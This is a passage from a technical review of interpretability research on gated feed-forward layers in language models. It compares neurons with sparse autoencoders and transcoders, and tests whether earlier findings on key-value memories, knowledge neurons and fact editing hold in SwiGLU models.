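Most released models aren't bilinear, so researchers often leave the feed-forward layer as it is and train a second network to describe it. The directions that this network learns form a dictionary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of network mentioned in the last section, approximates the layer's output vector y as

y ≈ b + Σⱼ fⱼ wⱼ

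where each wⱼ is a learned direction and each fⱼ is zero or positive. Training pushes most of the fⱼ to zero at any given token. A transcoder uses the same sum but computes the fⱼ from the layer's input, so it can stand in for the whole layer.

The simplest kind of transcoder computes each feature as fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ·x + cⱼ). Each feature is an ungated neuron with a single key eⱼ, a value wⱼ and a coefficient fⱼ that is never negative. Training such a transcoder on a SwiGLU layer therefore approximates the layer with the kind of ungated key-value memory that Geva and colleagues described.

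Researchers train dictionaries because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* adds that an interpretable feature is typically a combination of a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A dictionary is meant to have one entry per concept and few active entries per token, but unlike the neurons, it only approximates what the layer computes.

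### Neurons scored as dictionary features

Ye and colleagues tested whether a learned dictionary is worth training by running feed-forward neurons through SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs. They used each coefficient as fⱼ and each value vector as wⱼ, and in a second version kept only the ten largest coefficients at each token. They credit Zhong and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, for the claim that SwiGLU fits the key-value view. The table gives the results for layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, with the neurons of an untrained model as a baseline.

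| Test | All neurons | Top ten per token | SAE | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic interpretation | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Sparse probing | 0.876 | 0.832 | 0.879 | 0.837 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.097 | 0.002 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.219 | 0.053 |
| Variance explained | 1.000 | 0.238 | 0.594 | 1.000 |

For automatic interpretation, GPT-4o reads texts that activate a feature, writes a short description of the feature, and uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. The procedure follows *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). The idea goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 to explain every neuron in GPT-2, whose feed-forward layers are ungated.

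Sparse probing, the classifier test mentioned earlier, looks for properties such as sentiment. Absorption measures how far a simple concept, such as "starts with S", is scattered over several features. Spurious correlation removal checks whether switching off a few features can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession.

From these and similar results, Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs offer very limited advantages over neurons. The gaps are small compared with the margins they report, about 0.25 on either side for automatic interpretation. But they also say the SAEs' slight lead on that test was consistent.

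### What an untrained model scores

The near-tie is less impressive because even the untrained model scores 0.656 on automatic interpretation, compared with 0.817 for the SAE. All neurons together cover 59% of that gap, and the top ten cover 94%. In layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, the untrained model scores 0.679 and the SAE 0.782. All neurons together score 0.710 there (30% of the gap), which is closer to the untrained model than to the SAE, while the top ten score 0.772 (90%).

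The top ten coefficients score much better, but their baseline isn't quite fair. Keeping only ten coefficients makes each neuron active on far fewer tokens, about one in 1,400 on average in Llama, and rarer activations may be easier to predict whether or not the neuron has a clear meaning. The right comparison for 0.807 would be the top ten coefficients of an untrained model, which the main results don't include. The SAE also lacks a matching baseline. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs yield interpretable features even on random transformers, so some of the SAE's 0.817 might not reflect what the model learned.

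The absolute scores mean little, and only the differences between columns are informative. According to the paper's appendix, GPT-4o labels 14 texts for each feature, and the feature is active on exactly two of them. If that is right, a judge that marked none as active would score 12/14, or 0.857, which is above every score in the row. A judge that marked two at random would average 0.755.

On sparse probing, the full set of neurons nearly matches the SAE, but the top ten score slightly below the untrained model. The same happens in Gemma-2-2B (0.768 against 0.798). The top ten keep up with the SAE on descriptions, where the full set is clearly behind, so neither version matches the SAE on both tests.

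The other two tests are harder to count in the neurons' favour. Neurons do better than the SAE on absorption, but so do random weights, so a low score doesn't require good features. On spurious correlation removal, the SAE is far ahead and the neurons do no better than random weights. (Ye and colleagues advise caution here because the test's results vary a lot with its settings.)

They put more trust in RAVEL, which edits one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's continent, and checks whether the others stay the same. The other attributes survived 95.5% of the time with neurons and 99.3% with the SAE. But the intended edit succeeded less than 1% of the time with either, and the other attributes would also survive an edit that did nothing.

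### The negative half

Ye and colleagues count a feature as active only if its value is above zero. SAE features can't be negative, so this rule leaves out nothing there, but it leaves out every text on which a gated neuron subtracts its value vector.

The top-ten version doesn't solve this. The main text describes it as keeping the largest activations, and the appendix specifies the largest absolute values. A coefficient of −6 can therefore take one of the ten places without counting as active. If strong coefficients are negative about half the time, the descriptions cover about five of the ten neurons kept at a typical token. A text with a coefficient of −6 could even be used as an "inactive" example.

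Without the cut, the rule counts too many texts as active. If a coefficient were equally likely to be positive or negative at each token, 99.9% of ten-token texts would contain at least one positive coefficient. Nearly every text would then count as active for nearly every neuron, which may be one reason why unfiltered neurons are harder to describe.

Sparse probing is less affected because the classifier receives the signed numbers and can use both positive and negative values. A fairer test of automatic interpretation would enter each neuron twice, once for each sign, and apply the same top-ten rule to the untrained model. Neurons might score better or worse on that test.

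### One annotator and 200 features

Ye and colleagues also evaluated the features by hand. One author read the ten texts that most strongly activated each of 50 random features per method in Gemma-2-2B, without knowing which method a feature came from. The author labelled a feature "superficial" if it followed a surface pattern, such as a particular word or punctuation mark, and "conceptual" if it followed a topic, a sentiment or something similar.

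| Method | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top ten per token | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

The SAE features were no more interpretable than the neurons, and the annotator saw a pattern in only about 30% of each. With 50 features per method, chance could shift such a count by about six in either direction, so this comparison can't reliably detect a modest difference. The transcoder had 27 interpretable features against 14 for the unfiltered neurons. That gap is too large to attribute to chance, although most of it comes from superficial features. The study did not include an untrained model for comparison, so it is unclear how many patterns the annotator would have found in noise.

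The annotator also guessed which method each feature came from, and was right for 86% of the unfiltered neurons but at most 28% of the features from any other method. The annotator based these guesses on the size and spread of the activation values rather than on the concepts.

### Do the two methods find the same features?

Even if neurons and dictionary features are about equally interpretable, they are mostly different features. Ye and colleagues matched each of the 9,216 value vectors in a Gemma-2-2B layer to the most similar of the transcoder's 16,384 output directions. Only 527 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9, which is 5.7% of the neurons and 3.2% of the transcoder's features. 41% of the neurons and 66% of the transcoder's features had no counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3.

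Ye and colleagues suggest that the transcoder may have split mixed neurons into simpler parts, or may have learned features that the layer doesn't have. Their data don't show which explanation is correct, but a low cosine is weak evidence for the second. Suppose a transcoder feature is the sum of 12 value vectors of equal length at right angles to each other. Its cosine with each of them is 1/√12, or about 0.29, so it would count as unmatched even though it consists entirely of the layer's own values.

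The search also looks for the highest cosine rather than the largest absolute value, so it misses a transcoder feature that points along −d, even if that feature matches a neuron that works by subtracting d. The true overlap is probably higher than 5.7%, possibly much higher.

The matched neurons were more often conceptual (16 of 50) than the unmatched ones (8 of 50), so a neuron is more likely to be interpretable on its own when a trained dictionary independently learns its value vector.

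### A description for every neuron

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without using a learned dictionary. They defined a neuron's activation as the full coefficient and, unlike Ye and colleagues, wrote separate descriptions for its positive and negative activations.

For each side, a language model reads 10 to 20 of the most strongly activating texts and proposes 25 descriptions. A second model, the simulator, uses each description to predict the neuron's activation at every token of new texts. The method keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real activations. The process costs about five cents per neuron.

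On 100 random neurons, the top-scoring machine-written descriptions had an average correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert who could revise each description while watching its score. These numbers depend heavily on the simulator as well as the neuron. Choi and colleagues had trained their simulator on machine-written descriptions. With a simulator not trained for the task, the averages fell to 0.38 for the machine and 0.34 for the human.

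A correlation of 0.61 means that the description accounts for 37% of the variation in activation. The test was also favourable, because 20 of the 25 texts used to score each neuron were the ones that activated it most strongly. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may not fit a neuron's weaker activations, which sometimes matter for the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. They also mention "bible" neurons that respond to text unrelated to the Bible.

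### Several patterns in one gate vector

We would expect to see neurons like the "bible" ones if a neuron's input side stored more than one pattern. Avrahamy and colleagues look for those patterns directly in the weights with a method called ROTATE. If a vector concerns a single concept, its vocabulary projection gives extreme scores to a few tokens and unremarkable scores to the rest. ROTATE therefore starts from a gate or value vector and rotates it to make the projection as peaked as possible, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It calls the resulting vector a "vocabulary channel", hides that channel's most extreme tokens, and starts again, 50 times per vector.

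One neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B has gate channels for "ride", "platform" and "school". Another, in the same layer, has channels for "until", for "negative" and for terms from interface programming. (Its "until" and "negative" texts give coefficients of opposite signs.)

In a sample of 20 gate vectors, 97% of the channels' tokens fell outside the top 200 of the neuron's ordinary vocabulary projection, so the channels don't simply reorder that projection's top tokens. The tokens' median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, about what randomly chosen tokens would have. The search may therefore be finding channels the neuron doesn't use, and evidence that it does use them has to come from the neuron's behaviour.

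Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 neurons in each of four layers. To test faithfulness, a language model wrote 40 sentences matching each gate channel's description and 40 neutral ones. The channel passed if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the neutral ones. To test completeness, a judge saw one of the 1,000 texts that activated the neuron most strongly and had to pick which of five descriptions belonged to the channel that best matched the text. The SAE rows replace the gate vector's channels with the 15 SAE features closest to that vector, and show results for the better of two ways of describing those features.

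| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, channels | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness, SAE features | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness, random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness, channels | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness, SAE features | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Completeness, random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

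The channels clearly beat chance, but they leave a lot unexplained, since more than half of them fail the faithfulness test in Gemma. The comparison with SAEs doesn't show that neurons are easier to interpret than SAE features. It uses SAE features as components of a neuron, which they weren't trained to be, and it allows 15 components for the SAE but 50 for ROTATE.

The best evidence that one gate vector contains several patterns comes from removing channels. Avrahamy and colleagues took each gate vector's 1,000 strongest inputs and assigned each input to the channel it matched best. Removing that channel from the gate vector drove the neuron's activation on those inputs towards zero, while removing a different channel left it almost unchanged. Some drop is expected, because the best-matching channel tends to contribute the most to g·x. But if every channel contributed a little to every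 input, removing one would not have reduced the activation so much.

The value vectors also seem to be mixtures. When the researchers inserted a value vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat words, the model produced tokens from the vector's channels. Removing a channel from the vector made that channel's tokens almost 90% less frequent, while removing a different channel made them slightly more frequent.

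For the key-value reading, this means that a typical gate vector works more like several keys with a shared value than like one key, because any one of the patterns can open the gate. The number of patterns is unknown, since 50 is a fixed budget and not a count of concepts. ROTATE also finds only patterns that show up as tokens, so it would miss, for example, a gate that responds to position in the text.

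The earlier comparison of neuron descriptions, where ROTATE did best on moderately activating texts, included Choi and colleagues' set. That result fits their own warning about weaker activations. One pattern can dominate the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, while the neuron's other patterns appear in texts that activate it less.

### Small circuits made of neurons

Even a mixed neuron can be useful for explaining what a model does on a particular input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares neurons with SAE features for this purpose, and two of its four authors also worked on the neuron descriptions. A circuit here is the set of units that produces a given behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". A neuron's activation is again the full coefficient.

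To test a circuit, the researchers replace every unit outside it with its average value and check that the model still prefers the right verb. They then replace only the units in the circuit and check that the preference disappears. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly. Circuits built from the coordinates of the layers' outputs had to be about 100 times larger.

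Whether neurons match SAE features depends on the method used to find the circuit. With integrated gradients, a standard attribution method that averages over many backward passes, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than SAE circuits. RelP removed this difference. It needs one backward pass, treats the sigmoid in each gate as a constant, and halves the gradient where g·x and u·x multiply, which avoids the double counting described earlier. Part of the neurons' poor reputation in circuit work may therefore come from the attribution methods used. SAE circuits were also allowed to include the SAE's reconstruction error, a unit that has no interpretation and that neuron circuits don't need.

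A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. In one of these tasks, the most important neuron at the subject noun was neuron 12056 in layer 19. The automatic descriptions of its two sides mention the Portuguese word "podem" and "direct references to objects or concepts". The researchers had to read the texts that activated it most strongly before they noticed that it goes negative on English plural subjects, which is why it matters for choosing the verb.

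They also traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used RelP to identify 257 neurons, then chose 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched the groups another team had found by using a learned dictionary on a different model. The match is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers knew which groups to look for and left out 234 neurons.

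The interventions are more convincing. Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Adjusting neuron 8079 in layer 23 alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

That neuron acts through its negative side, as do 13 of the 23 in the Texas circuit. A method that counts only positive coefficients as active would have missed all 13.

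These results are compatible with the evidence that gate vectors hold several patterns. On a question about state capitals, only one of a neuron's patterns is likely to be present, so the neuron can have a single clear role there and a different one in other texts. A label such as "say a capital" is then reliable within the circuit but not as a general description of the neuron. This matters most for uses that apply one label everywhere, such as searching all of a model's neurons for a concept or switching off every neuron with a certain description. A dictionary feature with only one meaning would suit these uses better, although the human study found a clear pattern in only 15 of 50 SAE features.

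## Which findings from ReLU and GELU models hold in gated models?

Much of what researchers believe about feed-forward memories comes from models without gates. The main examples are a small model trained on Wikipedia and Meta's OPT family, which use ReLU, and BERT and GPT-2, which use GELU. Researchers have since tested some of these findings in gated models, but often with different methods, so the old and new results are hard to compare directly.

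### Keys match patterns that people recognise

In 2020, Geva and colleagues tested their conjecture about keys on a 16-layer ReLU model trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked ten keys at random from each layer, for a total of 160 of the model's 65,536 keys. For each key, they ran the model on every prefix of the training sentences and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients. A graduate student then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

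The annotators found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the fragments fitted a pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow. For example, one key responded to fragments ending in "substitutes". Patterns of meaning became more common from layer 10, such as a key in the last layer that responded to text about television shows.

Keys and values matched only in the upper layers. There, for up to 3.5% of neurons, the value's top token was the word that came next after the fragment that most strongly activated the key, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing. In the first ten layers, the rate was close to zero.

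Three fragments out of 25 is a lenient threshold, and the study had no comparison with random directions. Later work on ungated models also found many neurons that don't fit the key-value reading. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found OPT neurons that respond to a token's position regardless of the text. In some layers of the largest OPT model, more than 70% of neurons were never active in over 20 million tokens. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other models. These neurons usually had clear interpretations.

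The closest comparison for gated models is the annotation study by Ye and colleagues, in which one person saw a pattern in only 14 of 50 Gemma-2 neurons. This doesn't show that gating makes keys harder to read. Their annotator read ten texts per neuron and gave it a single label, while the annotators in 2020 could list several patterns that each covered a few fragments. The models also differ in size, vocabulary and training data.

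The finding that a key holds several patterns has better support in gated models. Avrahamy and colleagues removed single patterns from gate vectors and found that each removal mostly affected the texts that matched that pattern. Gated neurons therefore respond to recognisable patterns, but it is unclear how many would pass the 2020 test. A fair repeat would apply the 25-fragment procedure to a ReLU model and a gated one, list positive and negative coefficients separately, and include random directions.

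### Values promote related tokens

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, did include random vectors when they studied the values. They sampled ten value vectors per layer from the same Wikipedia model and from a 12-layer GPT-2. Annotators read the top 30 tokens in each vector's vocabulary projection and looked for concepts that covered at least four of them.

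| Model | Top tokens that fit a concept, value vectors | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia model (ReLU) | 55.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-2 (GELU) | 37% | 16% |

One GPT-2 value vector promoted the tokens "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". People find concepts in a fair share of random token sets, but they clearly find them more often in the tokens that value vectors promote.

The researchers then used the vectors to change GPT-2's output. They picked ten value vectors that favour words like "safe" and "thank" and set their coefficients to 3. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. This experiment is better evidence than the annotations because it shows that the vectors affect the output roughly as one would predict from their top tokens.

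Some value vectors in gated models are as clear as those in ReLU and GELU models. Avrahamy and colleagues report that Hong and colleagues (2025) found "concept vectors", value vectors whose top tokens all concern one concept, in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. Switching off the neurons for these vectors makes the model worse at producing knowledge about that concept.

But concept vectors are unusual. Avrahamy and colleagues measured how far a few tokens stand out in each vector's vocabulary projection. The median concept vector scored higher than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and higher than 95% in OLMo-7B. We therefore can't infer from their existence what a typical value vector looks like, or get a figure to compare with the 37% and 16% for GPT-2.

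For gated models, the claim that feed-forward layers promote tokens needs more revision than the claim that they encode concepts. In 2022, Geva and colleagues argued that layers build predictions by raising the scores of good candidates rather than by lowering those of bad ones. They took the ten largest contributions in a layer of a 24-layer GPT-2 and measured how each changed a token's score. When a token rose to first place and stayed there, the largest upward change averaged 8.5 and the largest downward change −4.9. When a leading token lost its place, the two were nearly equal in size (4.0 and −3.6), which suggests that it lost mainly because other tokens rose.

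*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* later revised this conclusion for the upper layers. Neurons that raise the probability of a set of tokens become more common from about the middle of the network, but neurons that lower the probability of a set of tokens become much more common at the very end. The pattern was similar in five GPT-2 models and in ungated Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

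In ReLU and GELU models, the neurons that promote a token are mostly different from those that suppress it. A gated neuron can do both with the same value vector, so its top tokens may be the ones it usually suppresses. The steering method of setting a neuron's coefficient to 3 also needs to change. The scale and sign of a SwiGLU coefficient are arbitrary, so a researcher should instead fix the length and direction of the neuron's contribution.

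### A few neurons hold a fact

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied individual facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, rather than concepts. They gave BERT, a GELU model that fills in missing words, sentences with the answer left out. They then scored each neuron by how much it contributed to the right answer.

Let P(c) be the probability of the right answer when one neuron's activation is c, and let w be the neuron's normal activation. The score is

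w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα = P(w) − P(0)

The left side is the version in the paper, which Dai and colleagues approximated in 20 steps. The right side follows from calculus and shows that the score is how much the model's probability would fall if someone switched off only that neuron.

For each fact, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored well on most of the differently worded prompts. Switching these neurons off lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When they picked neurons by activation size instead, both changes were below 2%.

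The 29% drop is less informative than two other results, because the score already measures the effect of switching a neuron off. First, facts about different relations, such as capitals and birthplaces, shared almost no neurons. Second, the neurons responded to web sentences that stated the fact with the answer hidden (0.49 on average), but hardly at all to sentences that mentioned only the fact's subject (0.02).

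The researchers adjusted a threshold until the average number of neurons per fact fell between two and five, and the right answer kept most of its probability when they switched those neurons off. The average of 4.13 therefore doesn't show that a fact needs only four neurons.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) disputes the storage claim even for ungated models. It applied the method to layer 11 of a model with 3,072 neurons per layer, using 20 prompts. Eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Switching off each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. The paper concludes that these neurons push the output towards function words and that attention supplies the facts.

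The increase is puzzling, because switching off any single neuron with a positive score should lower the probability. Perhaps the neurons act differently when removed together, or the replication calculated the scores another way. The test shows that a high score alone is not evidence of storage, but it covers one layer and few prompts, so it doesn't overturn the BERT results.

The scoring method works unchanged for gated neurons. One can raise the coefficient, the activated gate, g·x or u·x from zero to its normal value. For a SwiGLU neuron, all four paths start at zero output and end at the normal output, so they give the same score, P(w) − P(0).

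Whether the conclusion holds is harder to say. In 2024, *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* still described the gated layers of Llama and Mistral as little explored. The concept vectors in Llama-2 and OLMo show that single gated neurons can affect what a model knows about a concept. So does the "Texas" group in Llama-3.1-8B, since suppressing it made the model name capitals of other states. But a neuron for Texas differs from one for the fact that Austin is its capital, and that circuit had 257 neurons, far more than four.

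The idea that each neuron stores one fact also faces a theoretical objection. At one fact per neuron, a feed-forward layer in Llama-3.1-8B could hold only 14,336 facts, even though it has 176 million weights. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) constructs layers in which the number of facts grows in proportion to W/log W, where W is the number of weights, and proves that no layer can achieve a better rate. This result concerns what a layer can store rather than what training produces, but the paper reports that the rate agrees with measurements of pretrained models.

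Gated neurons can thus influence factual answers, but the stronger claim that a handful of them store each fact has little support.

### Editing a fact in the output matrix

Fact editing uses a weaker version of the key-value reading that also holds in gated models. Let c be the vector of all the coefficients in a layer at one token, and D the output matrix, whose columns are the value vectors. In editing papers, the "key" is the whole vector c and the "value" is the whole output Dc. The gate changes how the model computes c, but the output is still linear in c, as it is in ReLU and GELU models.

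To edit a fact, a researcher records c₁ at the last token of the subject, for example "Eiffel Tower". The researcher then searches for an output v₁ that would make the model give the new answer. The editing method ROME (2022) changes D so that it turns c₁ into v₁. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, write the change as

Δ = (v₁ − Dc₁)c₁ᵀ / (c₁·c₁)

The edit has to correct the output by r = v₁ − Dc₁, and Δc₁ equals r exactly. For another text with coefficients c, the edit changes the output by r(c₁·c)/(c₁·c₁), so its side effect depends on how much c overlaps with c₁.

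Suppose an invented layer has three neurons, with coefficients c₁ = (2, −1, 0) for the edited subject. The edit adds 0.4r to the first value vector, subtracts 0.2r from the second and leaves the third unchanged. The output for the edited subject changes by 2 × 0.4r + (−1) × (−0.2r) = r, as intended. For a text with coefficients (1, 2, 5), the output changes by 0.4r − 0.4r = 0, although that text uses both of the edited neurons. Negative coefficients cause no difficulty. A successful edit is not evidence that each neuron stores one fact, because the edit changes the value vector of every neuron with a nonzero coefficient in c₁.

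Gating does make the formula depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Double the first neuron's up vector and halve its value vector, and the model computes the same function as before. But the two coefficient vectors become (4, −1, 0) and (2, 2, 5), and the same formula now changes the second text's output by 6/17 of r, or 35%. Weighting the update by the inverse covariance of the coefficients removes this dependence. (ReLU layers have the same freedom of scale, while GELU layers don't.)

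Later methods handle many facts at once. MEMIT (2023) fits thousands of edits by least squares and spreads them over several layers. *AlphaEdit* (2024) also collects coefficient vectors from texts whose facts should stay the same. It restricts the change to directions orthogonal to those vectors, so Δc is zero for each of them. The paper reports that editing performance improved by an average of 36.7% across Llama 3, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

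Suresh and Hariharan repeated the AlphaEdit experiments and added five models. They made 2,000 edits per model, replacing true facts with false ones. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last column of the table shows how well the models did on prompts about related subjects that the edits should not affect.

| Model | Feed-forward layer | Success before and after | Success on rephrased prompts | Related facts before and after |
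|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GELU | 22.1 → 99.5 | 94.6 | 78.1 → 66.1 |
| GPT-J | GELU | 15.7 → 99.8 | 96.1 | 83.4 → 75.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | SwiGLU | 7.8 → 99.3 | 93.4 | 89.5 → 69.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SwiGLU | 11.2 → 97.5 | 90.9 | 87.1 → 66.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | SwiGLU | 15.3 → 91.7 | 87.0 | 85.1 → 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SwiGLU | 15.7 → 99.8 | 88.8 | 84.0 → 80.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | GeGLU | 12.8 → 45.3 | 48.2 | 86.1 → 55.2 |
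| Phi-3-3.8B | SwiGLU | 46.4 → 48.9 | 50.0 | 54.5 → 49.7 |

Editing works about as well in the Llama and Qwen models as in the ungated ones. The damage to related facts varies, but not according to whether the model is gated. The three Llama models lost 21 to 25 points and Qwen lost 4, while the ungated GPT-2 XL lost 12 and GPT-J lost 8.

Gemma-2 and Phi-3 are also gated, but the gate probably isn't why editing failed in these models. Before any editing, Phi-3 gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one on 46% of prompts, and Suresh and Hariharan found that it gave "Paris" and "Berlin" about the same probability. They suggest this is because Phi-3 stores its gate and up matrices as one block. Storing them together doesn't change what the layer computes, so the problem is more likely in the software, and the test is weak evidence about editing gated layers.

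For Gemma-2, they blame the normalisation that follows the feed-forward layer. This could plausibly explain why an edit doesn't add the intended correction to the residual stream, but it can't explain a failure to protect other facts. If Δc is zero, the layer's output and its normalised version are unchanged. D is still linear in Gemma-2, so a method that accounted for the normalisation when choosing v₁ might work better, but they didn't test this.

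The success rates also make editing look better than it is, in both gated and ungated models. They compare only two probabilities, and Suresh and Hariharan found that edited models often produced incoherent text. After 5,000 edits, the success rate had fallen to 48–49%, no better than chance, in all four models they tested, two gated and two ungated. After 10,000, it was 98% in GPT-J and 69% in Llama-3-8B but still below 50% in the other two. Suresh and Hariharan don't know whether GPT-J's recovery is real.

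A successful edit also doesn't show where the model originally stored the fact. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, added noise to the subject of a sentence and then restored the original activations of one component at a time. Restoring early feed-forward layers helped most to recover the right answer in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, while restoring early attention layers helped most in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

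Llama and Qwen both use SwiGLU, so gating alone can't explain this difference. The evidence from Qwen is also mixed. Disrupting its early attention layers in a second experiment had little effect, but a third method again pointed to attention. If Qwen does rely more on attention for facts, the 99.8% success rate in a slightly larger Qwen model suggests that an edit can override a fact even when it is made somewhere the model doesn't store that fact.

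### Neurons that weaken what they read

Gerstner and Schütze compared 12 gated models and found that neurons which write against their up vector are most common in late layers. Earlier studies of GPT-2 and OPT found such neurons near the input, so Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models are quite different inside, but the studies measured different things.

| Study | Models | What counts as weakening | Where |
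|---|---|---|---|
| *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* | GPT-2, Pythia-160M (GELU) | value vector nearly opposite to the key | mostly the first quarter |
| Voita and colleagues | OPT (ReLU) | value vector lowers the tokens that activate the neuron | first half |
| Gerstner and Schütze | 12 gated models | value vector opposite to the up vector | late layers |

In GPT-2, almost all neurons that are active on a very large share of tokens have values nearly opposite to their keys. The paper lists this among several "mysteries" and doesn't explain it.

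Voita and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to between one and five tokens, usually variants of the same word, without comparing keys with values. They found 5,351 such neurons in the largest OPT model. One responds to "weather", promotes "patterns" and "conditions" as next words, and suppresses "weather" itself. More than 80% of these neurons suppressed the tokens that activated them. The researchers suggest that the model is removing the current word to make room for the next one.

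Voita and colleagues searched for the OPT neurons only in the lower half of the network, which partly explains their location. The late layers of GPT-2 also contain many of the suppression neurons described earlier. These neurons too weaken a prediction already in the residual stream, although their weights may not have a strongly negative cosine.

Closed gates reduce the contrast further. When neurons are classified by their average response instead of their weights, nearly all of those in the first layer of OLMo-1B weaken what they read. The early layers of a gated model can therefore behave like those of GPT-2, even if the weights suggest the opposite.

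Another part of the GPT-2 result does seem to hold in gated models, though the evidence comes from only one. In GPT-2, neurons that are active more often tend to write against what they read. Gerstner and Schütze found the same tendency in a later run of OLMo-7B, where neurons with a lower up–value cosine had their gates open more often.

The GPT-2 result about location doesn't hold in gated models when judged by the weights alone. Gating may not be the cause, because the two groups of models also differ in size, training data, vocabulary and the way they represent position. The 12 gated models have between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, while the GPT-2 and Pythia models used to establish the result have a few hundred million or fewer. The length of training may matter too, because the first quarter of OLMo-1B's layers changed substantially during training.

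### Few models differ only in the gate

Isolating the effect of gating requires two models that differ only in the feed-forward layer. Such pairs are rare, and most researchers who trained them were studying something else. Shazeer and the 2021 re-test compared prediction error, and Sun and colleagues compared extreme values in two 7-billion-parameter models. Oh and colleagues came closest to the key-value question. They trained small GELU and SwiGLU models and found that training matches values to keys in both, but less strongly with SwiGLU.

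*Physics of Language Models* (2024) provides the most relevant comparison for factual memory. It measured how many facts a model can store. The researchers trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with attributes such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They then used the models' prediction errors to calculate how many bits of this knowledge each model had learned per parameter.

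After 1,000 exposures to each fact, GPT-2-style and Llama-style models both stored about 2 bits per parameter. After only 100 exposures, the GPT-2-style models stored up to 1.3 times as much as the Llama-style models. The researchers then changed the Llama design back towards GPT-2 one part at a time. In the larger models, replacing the gated layer with an ungated SiLU layer noticeably raised capacity, while changing SiLU to GELU didn't.

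This is good evidence that gating itself slows the learning of rare facts, at least in this artificial setting. The researchers attribute the slowdown to less stable training. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), a later paper in the series, found that gated layers do slightly better on reasoning tasks, so learning facts more slowly doesn't make them worse overall.

Neither paper shows whether the two designs store facts in the same way. In the 2024 results, models without any feed-forward layers stored as much per parameter as the others after 1,000 exposures, so attention layers can also hold facts.

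Anyone with the weights of a matched GELU and SwiGLU pair could easily make the missing comparison of where weakening neurons occur by plotting the cosines by layer. If the weakening neurons were early in the GELU model and late in the SwiGLU model, gating would be the likely cause. If they were late in both, size, data or training would better explain the difference from GPT-2.

### Verdicts

The table separates claims that have fared differently in gated models, even where they come from the same study.

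| Finding | Original models | Verdict for gated models | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys match recognisable patterns | Wikipedia model (ReLU) | Holds with changes | Gate vectors hold several patterns, but the share of readable neurons is unknown |
| Values encode concepts | Wikipedia model, GPT-2 | Holds for some neurons | Llama-2 and OLMo have clear concept vectors, but these are unusual |
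| Values promote their top tokens | Wikipedia model, GPT-2 | Holds with changes | The neuron may subtract its value vector |
| Single neurons influence factual answers | BERT | Holds | Interventions in Llama and OLMo change what the models produce |
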